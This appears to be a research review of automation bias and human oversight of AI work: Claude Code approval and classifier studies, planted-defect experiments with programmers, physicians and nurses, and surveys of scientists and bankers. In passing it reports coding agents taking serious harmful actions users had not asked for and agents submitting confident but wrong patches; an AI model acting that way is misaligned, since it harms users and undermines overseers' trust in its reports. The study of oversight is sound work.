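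In their published reply, Wickens and colleagues objected that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. A plant valve didn't close, but the procedure system kept working. A working assistant would be expected to help people deal with broken equipment, and a more capable one might help more. The equivalent in the habitat would be a scrubber that wears out while the assistant reports it correctly. The experiment didn't test the prediction, which was about what happens when the assistant is wrong.

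This is the strongest of their objections. If it is right, the nuclear result and the meta-analysis are compatible, because they concern different failures.

Their objection to the measure of situation awareness is less convincing. The measure tested whether operators knew which plant readings were important at a given moment. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, and that the answers partly reflect general knowledge of the plant. The first point is fair. The second is weaker because the study compared crews under more than one setting, and their general knowledge shouldn't have grown just because the automation did more. The more automated settings seem to have helped them recognise what mattered, perhaps because the procedure system drew their attention to it.

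With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate loss after failures. A Bayesian analysis could show how strongly the data favour no loss over a loss of a given size. The small sample is a poor explanation for the rise in situation awareness, however, because the experiment did detect it.

The operators reported feeling more "out of the loop" as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight because performance hadn't suffered. Wickens and colleagues thought it deserved more, because the operators had been asked directly about the predicted problem. Both positions are reasonable, since operators may sense that they are losing track of what the system is doing before it affects their work, or they may feel uneasy and do the job just as well.

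Expertise could also explain some of the difference. Licensed operators know the plant well and may not need to do every step by hand to keep track of it. The meta-analysis found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but it included only three experiments with experts, which is too few to tell. The nuclear experiment can't separate expertise from complexity either, because its participants were more expert and their task was more complex. A habitat crew would fall somewhere between the two groups, because the engineer would know the scrubber as well as an operator knows a reactor, but the geologist on duty that morning might not.

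Wickens and colleagues conclude that it remains an open question whether the trade-off applies to complex real work. Another experiment with licensed crews could do much to settle it. At each degree of automation, the procedure system would occasionally skip a step or report an open valve as closed, and the experimenters would count how many of these errors the crews caught.

More automation also doesn't have to leave the operator with less control. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, summarises the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's argument that automation and human control are separate dimensions, and that a good design can have a lot of both. A digital camera, for example, senses the light and steadies the image automatically while the photographer controls the final picture. But the photographer can also see whether the picture came out well, whereas a crew member who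 can cancel the new service date can't tell from the summary that it is a bad one.

### When the operator approves fewer steps

AI agents are AI systems with tools that let them act, for instance by running code or sending messages. Programmers who use them often have to decide how many steps to approve. For a long time, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had to approve each action by default, but they could also let it run without approval.

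Experienced users turn on full automatic approval more often. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. This would be a large drop in oversight if approvals were the only form of oversight.

These more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, during about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching the work and stepping in when needed, so fewer approvals would not necessarily mean less oversight.

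The interruption figures support this only weakly. A new user who approves each action can refuse a bad one, which doesn't count as an interruption. A user on automatic approval can stop the agent midway only by interrupting it, so she would interrupt more even if she objected to the same number of actions.

The interruption rate per turn can also rise while the rate per action falls. Suppose a new user's turns each contain 10 actions and an experienced user's contain 30. If the new user interrupts 5% of turns and the experienced user interrupts 9%, the new user interrupts once every 200 actions and the experienced user about once every 333.

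People also interrupt agents for reasons other than finding an error. Anthropic used its own model to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, users found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and in 7% they had received enough help to continue alone. These interruptions are a useful sign that users are paying attention, but they don't show what share of the agent's errors users caught.

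The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Each question interrupts the work and shows the user a point where the agent had to choose, but it won't help the user catch an error that gives no visible sign.

Still, approvals may have been catching few errors, in which case giving them up loses little. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

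Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier that blocks risky actions stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and people caught only 6 of those. Adding the human approvals to the automated check would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, so the approvals added almost no protection as a second check, at least for blatant errors of this kind.

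Two facts about the study make its result somewhat less convincing. Anthropic ran it on its own product and used the result to justify making the automated check the default for new sessions on several paid plans in August 2026. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so a dangerous command could not harm anything they cared about. A programmer who could lose a week's work might read more carefully.

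But real users don't seem to read these prompts very critically either, and they approve 97% of them. That's partly to be expected, since most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans come up less often than commands and describe the work at a level where users have opinions. The difference suggests that the number of approvals is a poor guide to how much thought goes into them. It doesn't prove that people catch more errors in plans, since they may reject a correct plan because they want something else.

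Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the test with paid testers, though the result was in the same direction. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in their work or in how careful they were, and another model did the grading.

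Anthropic compared human approval with an automated check that replaced it, so none of this tests what happens when somebody removes an approval step without replacing it. A habitat crew that did so would miss whatever little its approvals had caught. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems. That review would be of much use only if people were far more careful than the testers were, which may be possible if there are only a few prompts to read.

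### Reviewing only the finished work

A user who no longer approves each step can still check the result, but may use the time saved to produce more work. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted the automated check submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), which someone then has to review.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people review AI agents' code less strictly as they gain experience. It covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least 10 pull requests from AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

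Two simple explanations for the trend don't fit. The typical pull request didn't get smaller over the period. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. The trend also varied among reviewers, with about half becoming more approving, 28% becoming less so and the rest not changing.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, meaning that reviewers came to approve by reflex. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned that the code was good would have approved more of it but inspected it just as closely. That doesn't follow, because someone who learns that errors are rarer is right to check less, as the formula for the best interval between checks shows. Good code also gives a reviewer less to comment on, so approvals would rise and comments would fall even if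 she read every line.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the code's quality, so the study can't show whether reviewers missed more errors. All the main agents were updated during 2025, so their code may have improved. Yu and colleagues found that a reviewer's own experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which is some evidence that better agents aren't the whole explanation. But reviewers may also have learned to give the agents clearer or more suitable tasks, which would have improved the code as the reviewers gained experience.

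Reviewers' median response time also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This includes any time the pull request spent in a queue after the agent opened it, so it is a poor measure of how long reviewers spent reading. The increase could mean that people had more to review and put off the agents' work.

The records of interruptions and reviews are therefore not enough to calculate a catch rate, because they count what people did but not how many errors there were to find. The experimenters know that number for the test with 1,053 testers because they inserted the errors themselves.

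### When the output reads better

Polished writing could hide errors even if the language model did the same work and asked for the same approvals. Readers often take clumsy writing as a sign that the writer was careless or confused, and look more closely. A model can write a wrong sentence as smoothly as a right one, so readers lose that sign.

Hua (2026), in *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing*, argues that as AI makes text easy to produce, evaluating it becomes the main constraint on office work. Hua also raises the problem of a language model smoothing over a speech recogniser's mistakes. For example, a recogniser might mishear a crew member's "the pressure didn't hold" as "the pressure did an hold". Somebody would probably notice that, but a language model that tidied it into "the pressure held" would remove the only clue to the error.

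Smoother integration could plausibly make errors harder to catch, but none of the experiments described so far varied how polished an output was while keeping its correctness the same. The AutoCAMS aid always presented its diagnoses in the same way, and the approval test changed which command people saw, not how well it read. So we can't tell from this evidence whether fluency helps or harms error detection. It could help, because clear prose takes less effort to read and an operator could use the effort she saves to check the facts.

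To isolate the effect of polish, a test would have to compare two versions that contain the same facts and omissions, are about the same length, and differ only in how smoothly they read. Comparing a polished summary with the assistant's rough notes wouldn't do this, because their content might differ too. If the notes had "CO2: same as yesterday" where the summary had "atmosphere normal", the notes would give a better clue to the assistant's mistake because they include the comparison it made.

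## How often do people miss the errors of current AI assistants?

To count the errors people miss, experimenters have to know where the errors are, and the easiest way is to plant them. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026 with programmers, doctors, nurses and volunteers solving puzzles, but their results vary too much to give a single miss rate. In the study that comes closest to measuring a catch rate, programmers fixed 39% of the silent errors overall, and the rate for individual errors ranged from 8% to 75%.

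### Code that passed its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 people to produce six short Python functions with a coding agent. Most participants rated their Python skills as intermediate. The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code with an obvious defect for the third.

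Each function had to pass a set of automatic checks before participants could hand it in. The checks caught the obvious defects, which a comment explained, but missed the silent ones. The experimenters had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality, so participants had no good reason to treat a pass as proof that a function was correct.

Participants readily noticed the obvious defects. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, 10 of 36 in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Between rounds, the experimenters showed them how their first three solutions had turned out. One participant, who had thought all three were fine, learned that one had failed, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly from then on. The first-round rate of 28% is therefore probably a better estimate of how often people fix silent defects when they have no reason to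 be suspicious.

The rate also depended heavily on the defect.

| What the function should do | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in the same room | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
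| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again while sorting | 6 of 12 |
| Work out what each member owes | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |

The experimenters had not seen this spread in their pilot, so they didn't know in advance which defects would be hard. With only six defects, the overall figure of 39% depends a lot on which ones they chose. The same programmers would have done far worse on six defects like the back-to-back classes.

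### Checking the wrong thing

In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed a defect, they had done more than the required checks. But in 23 of those 65, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.

Generic checks often can't expose a particular defect. If a member pays a charge and then gets a full refund, she should owe nothing, but the faulty billing function still shows the charge. Someone who tests many charges but never a refund won't see this error. Similarly, a crew member in the habitat could confirm the summary's "atmosphere normal" by comparing today's carbon dioxide with yesterday's, which would repeat the mistake the summary made.

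Asking the same agent again may have a similar weakness. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), coding agents attempted each of 50 programming problems five times. An agent running GPT-5 submitted a finished-looking patch in all 250 runs, but on 19 problems all five patches were wrong. The wrong patches for each of these problems tended to be similar, so the agent was repeating the same mistake. An agent might notice mistakes when reviewing code that it missed when writing it, but a second opinion from the same model is still worth less than it appears.

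In 40 of the 71 cases, participants examined a risk specific to the task. In five of these, they checked a plausible but different risk, and in the other 35 they obtained evidence that could reveal the defect. In five of those 35 cases, they didn't recognise what the evidence meant, much like the AutoCAMS students who opened the contradictory readings and followed the aid anyway. Participants recognised the defect in the other 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways.

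Most failures therefore happened before the participant had any evidence of the defect, which also helps explain the improvement in the second round. Participants did extra checks about as often as in the first round, in roughly 92% of cases, but they recognised the defect in 19 of 35 cases, up from 11 of 36. This improvement remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for which tasks people had, but the apparent increase in well-aimed checks could be due to chance.

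### Confidence, time and skill

Participants' confidence ratings gave almost no warning of missed errors. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a silent defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. For the back-to-back classes, which 11 of 12 people got wrong, the average rating was 4.1. Seeing their first-round results didn't make their confidence noticeably more accurate in the second round.

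Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat better. Of the sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and failed to fix the other, ten rated their checking higher on the task they got right, and one rated it lower. But people who generally gave high ratings weren't necessarily more thorough than those who gave low ones, so a supervisor couldn't use the ratings to compare employees.

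People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time was probably a result of the catch, because someone who finds a defect also has to repair it and test the repair. The difference therefore doesn't show that another five minutes would have caught more defects. People also spent 62% of the time without typing on the tasks they got right and 43% on the ones they got wrong. This difference is hard to interpret for the same reason, since they may have been reading and thinking, or just waiting for the agent to finish a repair.

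The experimenters also tracked participants' gaze with smart glasses and their heart and breathing with a watch. Neither reliably indicated who would catch a defect.

Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People who use agents often may learn how to get work out of them without learning where that work tends to go wrong.

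### A warning that seemed to wear off

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said that seeing an assistant cite an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it" and prompted more checking. The experiment suggests that such an effect may be brief. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

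Only six people produced those 11 results, so the comparison is fragile. A statistical test that accounted for this gave a p-value of 0.046, barely under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the experimenters call the result suggestive.

A further reason for doubt is that participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure in the same round fixed it about 40% of the time. If the effect of a warning simply wore off, the six people should have fixed defects at about the same rate, or four or five of the 11. One good result might reassure people so much that they check less than they did at the start, but it is at least as plausible that these six would have done badly anyway.

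Across all orders, people fixed about 40% of silent defects both before and after the visible failure, so it made no measurable difference. In the AutoCAMS experiment, by contrast, one early failure greatly reduced wrong acceptances. The type of failure may matter. The AutoCAMS students learned that the aid could give a wrong diagnosis, and then had to catch another wrong diagnosis. The programmers saw the automatic checks catch a defect, which could equally have taught them that the checks work.

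### Doctors with wrong advice

Doctors often can't check an AI's advice within seconds, as programmers can by running a test. Several experiments suggest that wrong advice from AI affects doctors considerably.

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, alongside their usual references. For half the physicians, the experimenters deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

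*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, while those given partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%.

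These averages include the three cases where the second group also had good advice. If its physicians did as well as the first group on those three, they got about 62% of the cases with flawed advice right, and the flawed advice lowered their accuracy on those cases by nearly 30 percentage points. Some of them had not looked at the advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT.

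Both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether physicians would have done better without it. Physicians still missed some of the AI's errors after 20 hours of training, but without an untrained group, the trial can't show whether the training helped.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. As with the programmers, skill in the work itself offered some protection, but even the most experienced radiologists misrated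 more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

### Nurses with misleading predictions

Unlike the physician trial, the nursing study included a condition without AI. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each judged 10 patients in a simulated remote monitoring task. They rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10, and did well if they rated patients heading for an emergency high and the others low.

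All participants could see the patients' vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's estimate of the percentage chance that the patient would soon need emergency care, its annotations of relevant data, both, or neither. Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. When the prediction was most wrong, performance got worse by more than 100%.

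The second figure comes from the ratings of concern, so it doesn't translate into a catch rate. It can't be a loss of correct answers because it is over 100%. It does show that the harm from a bad prediction was larger than the benefit from a good one, at least at the extremes the experimenters tested.

The annotations had surprisingly little influence. Participants tended to go along with a wrong prediction, which the screen showed as a solid red bar, even when the annotated data in front of them didn't support it. Part of this evidence against the prediction came from the AI itself.

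### Puzzles and "cognitive surrender"

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), used puzzles that anyone can attempt but whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

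Participants in the AI conditions could consult GPT-4o on each question. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer about half the time and the obvious wrong answer, with a confident explanation, the rest of the time. The three experiments and a small online replication had 1,372 participants in total.

In the first experiment, people without AI answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with AI answered 71.0% correctly when the AI was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half the questions and followed 79.8% of the wrong answers it gave them. Their confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people without AI, even though about half the AI's answers were wrong.

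The drop from 45.8% to 31.5%, or 14.3 percentage points, is a better estimate of the harm than the 79.8% figure. Some people counted as following the AI's wrong answer would have given it anyway, because it was the one people tend to think of on their own. People also chose when to ask the AI, and they may have asked mostly when they were stuck.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, in which people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and stop reasoning for themselves. They see it as broader than automation bias, which they tie to specific errors. The results are consistent with cognitive surrender, but also with people reading the explanation, thinking about it and finding it convincing. As in AutoCAMS, we can't tell from people's answers alone how carefully they checked the AI.

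A 30-second limit on each question made people less accurate overall, but didn't make them noticeably more likely to follow the AI's wrong answers. Money and feedback had a larger effect. In the third experiment, participants who earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right, rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group.

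Even so, the incentives didn't remove the harm from wrong AI answers. With incentives and feedback, people got 45.5% of the questions right when the AI was wrong and 64.2% when they had no AI. The control group got 30.7% and 42.4% right. The group with incentives and feedback did better in both situations, but its accuracy was about 19 percentage points lower with a wrong AI than with no AI, compared with about 12 points lower in the control group. The comparison is rough because each person answered only one question without AI.

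The findings may be significant for anyone who manages people, as Wharton Executive Education (2026) suggests. But an employee preparing a budget knows more about it than a volunteer knows about a trick question, and has more at stake than the volunteer's 20 cents.

### The task and the interface

The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 notes that automation bias varies with the task and the interface. The six programming defects illustrate the effect of the task, since the same people using the same screen fixed most of the billing defects and almost none of the scheduling ones. The red bar in the nursing study suggests an effect of the interface, because the same AI's predictions swayed people far more than its annotations did. (The two also contained different information, so the red bar itself may not deserve all the blame.)

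Tasks probably vary partly because some output is harder to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education, reports that people defer to AI more often when its output is harder to verify. A check can also be hard to think of, even when it is easy to carry out. Testing two back-to-back classes takes a few seconds, but only one participant in 12 got that defect right.

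The experiments also differ in almost everything else that could affect how many errors people miss.

| Study | Participants | Wrong AI outputs | Stakes | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers, mostly intermediate | One in three silently wrong, one in three visibly wrong | Short exercises | Coding agent with planted defects |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians trained in using AI | 3 of 6 in one group | Invented patients | GPT-4o with planted errors |
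| Ohio State University | 450 nursing students, 12 nurses | Ranged from accurate to badly wrong over 10 cases | Simulated monitoring | Custom-built predictor |
| Shaw and Nave | 1,372 people in a laboratory or online | About half | Puzzles, with small payments for some | GPT-4o with hidden instructions |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40, after 10 correct | Test readings | Simulated AI product |

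The age of the model matters less here than it would in a test of what AI can do, because the experimenters decided how often GPT-4o was wrong. A newer model under the same instructions would have been wrong just as often. The kind of error could differ, however, because the experimenters planted only errors they had thought of. The mistakes that newer models still make may be harder to find, since these models no longer make the obvious ones. Newer models may also explain a wrong answer more persuasively.

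### Why a miss rate doesn't carry over to work

The programmers failed to fix 61% of silent defects, but that figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of AI errors a workplace will miss. When experimenters set the share of wrong outputs, they made it 30% or more, excluding the radiologists' first 10 cases. Error rates in some real work are close to that. On the 50 programming problems in *Confident and Wrong*, agents using GPT-5 and Llama 4 were wrong on all five attempts at 19 and 33 problems respectively, while an agent using a Gemini model was consistently wrong on only 4. An assistant that does routine work may make an important error only once in hundreds of outputs.

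When errors are that rare, people are likely to miss a larger share of them, partly because of the prevalence effect. Finding each error would also take more time, so many people would check less, which would be the right choice for low-stakes work.

Anthropic's test of approvals comes closer to this situation. Only 13.6% of its testers refused the one dangerous command among their ordinary prompts, well below the programmers' 39%. But approving a command is a different task from reviewing a function, so the rarity of the error can't explain the whole difference.

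A workplace could have a higher miss rate and still let far fewer errors through if its assistant is wrong less often. Over 1,000 outputs, an assistant that is silently wrong one time in three makes about 333 errors, and people who miss 61% of them let about 203 through. An assistant that is wrong one time in 200 makes five errors, so only four or five get through even if people miss 90% of them. That may be acceptable for an office producing internal reports, but even one missed error could be too many for a crew deciding when to service its only scrubber.

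Other differences could lower the miss rate at work. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the exercises felt unimportant and that high-stakes work would get a closer check. People also know their own projects better than a function they first saw five minutes ago, and a colleague may spot what they missed. But the miss rate could also be higher at work, because people have deadlines and other duties, and nobody shows them after every third task which of their answers were wrong. To find out which effects are stronger, an employer would have to plant errors in its own work at roughly their natural rate.

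## How is AI built into science, management and operations, and who checks it?

In ordinary work, nobody plants the AI's errors or counts them in advance. How many go unnoticed depends partly on what people do with the output before using it, which varies considerably between a laboratory, a bank and a satellite control centre.

### Research code that runs

In an invented but typical case, a medical researcher has two tables about the same 1,000 patients, one with their blood pressure and one with the treatment each received. She asks ChatGPT to combine them, and it writes ten lines of code. She pastes the code into her program, runs it, and bases her analysis on the resulting table.

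Researchers who use AI to write code usually check it by seeing whether it runs. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 written accounts in which researchers described one recent programming task, how they used an AI tool for it, and how they decided the result was acceptable. They could classify 506 of the accounts. Preparing data, as in the example, was the most common task.

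| How the researcher checked | Share of 506 accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Looked at the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Compared the output with an earlier or known result | 7.5% |
| Used a set of automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked another person to check | 2.0% |

About half the accounts mentioned only one kind of check. The three researchers counted only the checks people explicitly mentioned, and people probably did more. About a third of the same people said they regularly used code review, so a colleague may have reviewed some of this code after its author had accepted it.

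The medical researcher could run the code and still miss a common mistake. Suppose one clinic's patient numbers begin with zeros, and the program reads them as text in one table and as numbers in the other, so patient 0042 in the first table is patient 42 in the second. A standard command for combining tables is designed to keep only patients that appear in both, so it would drop all 300 of that clinic's patients without an error message. If those patients were the sickest, the average blood pressure, calculated from the other 700, would be a few points too low.

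A computer reports an error when it can't carry out an instruction, but not when it carries out one the researcher didn't intend. She might notice if the average came out at 900, but 128 looks plausible, and she ran the analysis because she didn't know the answer. If the wrong number supports her hypothesis, she has even less reason to look again. A programmer testing a billing function can spot a wrong result more easily because he can work out what a customer should owe.

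Counting the rows before and after combining the tables would reveal the mistake in seconds. The hard part is thinking of the check, as it was with the back-to-back classes in the programming experiment. *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (2025) recommends that scientists set up testing and validation procedures, and notes that scientific code often depends on conventions in the field that an AI tool trained on general code won't capture.

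### More code and a feeling of productivity

The accounts come from a larger survey, which O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) first posted as *More code, less validation*. In July and August 2025, they questioned 868 scientists who program, nearly all in the United States and many of them graduate students. The team recruited volunteers, mainly through mailing lists, so the respondents don't represent scientists in general.

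The team measured how productive people felt with AI by averaging their agreement with statements such as "I am more productive when using this tool" on a scale of 1 to 5. The mean was 3.9. The team also asked how often people tested their code, had others review it, kept a record of changes, and used a system that automatically builds and tests each new version. Nearly a fifth of the 868 respondents had not heard of any of these practices.

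Scientists felt more productive with AI if they had less programming experience or used fewer of these practices, but the two factors together explained only 4% of the differences in scores. The best single predictor was the number of lines of AI-written code they usually accepted at once, which explained about 10%. That link was nearly as strong when the team left out the statement about producing more lines of code.

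In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, O'Brien, Parker and colleagues suggest that scientists may judge their productivity by how much code they generate rather than how much they validate. That could be true, but beginners may also gain the most from AI, and some respondents said they accepted long drafts intending to rewrite them. The survey measured perceived productivity but not errors, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

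Of the scientists who used AI, 515 reached their tool through a web browser and only 100 through their programming software. Most therefore seem to have had to move the code across from a separate window themselves, which gave them an opportunity to check it. Many still did little more than run it. This complicates the idea that smooth integration is what stops people checking, since they also need to know what to check for.

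People's confidence in their own checking wasn't reliably related to the checks they reported. That confidence went up with their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task. Less experienced programmers trusted the tool more than themselves, and experienced ones trusted themselves more.

Both papers are about code, and a summary of scientific literature is harder to check because there is nothing to run. Suppose a researcher has an assistant summarize 40 papers in one page. She could catch an invented paper within minutes by looking up the references. To find that the summary changed "lowered blood pressure in men" to "lowered blood pressure", she would have to open that paper. If the assistant left out the one trial that found no effect, nothing on the page would point to it, just as nothing in the habitat's summary pointed to carbon dioxide. She would notice only if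 she already knew of the trial or went through all 40 papers herself.

### Reports that someone else might check

The best-known early evidence on AI in office work is a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Le and Kunz, in *When humans stop thinking*, cite its main findings that on tasks suited to the model, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. On a task chosen to be beyond the model's abilities, consultants who used it did worse than those who didn't.

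That experiment is an outdated guide to what AI can do, because a task that a 2023 model failed may be easy for a current one. It also compared finished work, which provides little evidence about why people accept a wrong answer. Later researchers have studied that more directly.

Le and Kunz's study, published in the *Journal of Service Management* in 2026, tested whether people check less when nobody will ask them about their checking. It consisted of six experiments with 1,370 participants, 160 of them service employees. In the first, participants played employees of a marketing agency whose client, a clothing shop, wanted four social media posts. The posts had to give the shop's opening hours and mention its click-and-collect service and free shipping on orders over $50. An AI wrote the posts, and each participant decided whether they were ready.

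A post that wrongly promised free shipping over $30, for example, would look as professional as a correct one. But checking is easy, because the participant has the three facts and only has to compare them with four short texts. So if people let errors through, the difficulty of checking is a weak explanation.

The high-accountability group learned that they were responsible for verifying everything the AI wrote and that their manager would review the result. The low-accountability group was more complacent and more likely to approve faulty output. The other experiments used different office tasks, such as a refund request and a warranty claim. Low accountability increased complacency most when the task was complex and people had a lot to do. Complacent people were less willing to check the AI's output when they shared the work with a team, perhaps because they expected someone else to do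 it.

The random assignment makes this good evidence that the instructions mattered. It is weaker evidence that accountability itself caused the difference, because the high-accountability group was also told to verify everything thoroughly, and that instruction alone may explain some of the effect. Two of the later outcomes, willingness to check and a tendency to trust wrong output, are also attitudes or inclinations more than counts of missed errors.

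Le and Kunz define complacency as intentionally neglecting to validate the output. This definition is narrower than the one used in most older research, and it excludes the AutoCAMS students who opened every necessary reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis. Making those students more accountable might have slowed them down, but they had already done the checks a manager would have asked about.

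The last experiment compared people accountable for the result with people accountable for following the proper process. Complacency was less likely to lead to commission errors among those accountable for the result. Someone accountable for the process can open the file, tick the box and feel she has done her job.

*The silent threat of AI complacency* (Wright, 2026) reports a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which two in three respondents said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it. Some of that output was presumably trivial, so relying on it unchecked wasn't always a mistake. Wright also describes an Australian lawyer who was sanctioned in late 2025 for filing documents with false AI-generated citations, which he admitted he hadn't verified. Court filings are unusual in that the other side has a strong reason to look up the citations, whereas an internal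 sales report may never be checked that closely.

### Loan files and job applications

Holding people responsible for results works only if the results become known, which in lending may take years. Suppose an AI agent reads a borrower's bank statements and prepares a loan file. It records a monthly income of $8,000 and monthly debt payments of $2,800, including the new loan. That is 35% of income, below the bank's limit of 40%. But the agent has overlooked a $600 car loan payment, and the true figure is 42.5%. The loan officer sees a complete file with a ratio under the limit and approves it.

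The bank might discover the mistake if the borrower stops paying, but she may well keep paying, and the bank will then count the file as another success. If the agent instead adds a debt that doesn't exist, the bank turns down a good borrower and never finds out that she would have repaid. Similarly, a hiring manager can discover that an AI-written summary overrated someone she hired, but she won't see how well the people she rejected would have worked. Without a separate check of the files, she would learn about only one kind of error.

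Properly checking AI-prepared documents can cost more than the AI saved. In the June 2026 American Banker article *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University imagines an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. He says the bank would probably be spending more than if someone had done the job the old way. He also expects companies to advertise the three minutes and leave out the hours of checking.

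The bank then has a reason to check less, because doing so saves money immediately, while losses from a bad loan come later. Hall thinks businesses will always be tempted to remove the human reviewers, because paying for both agents and people costs more. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services to banks, says reviewers will probably agree with the AI if their employer rewards speed.

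Bankers seem worried about automation bias. When Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework, 34% chose automation bias, ahead of misaligned incentives (27%), a skills gap (21%) and staff using unapproved AI tools (17%). But the poll measured opinions, and the article describes no loan that went wrong because a reviewer missed an AI's error. The closest it comes is quoting Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank, who said, "I can see where verification doesn't happen like it should." Because feedback in lending is slow, the lack of known cases is only weak reassurance.

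### Twice as many changes to the code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double each engineer's output within a year. The measure of output was the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company had accepted.

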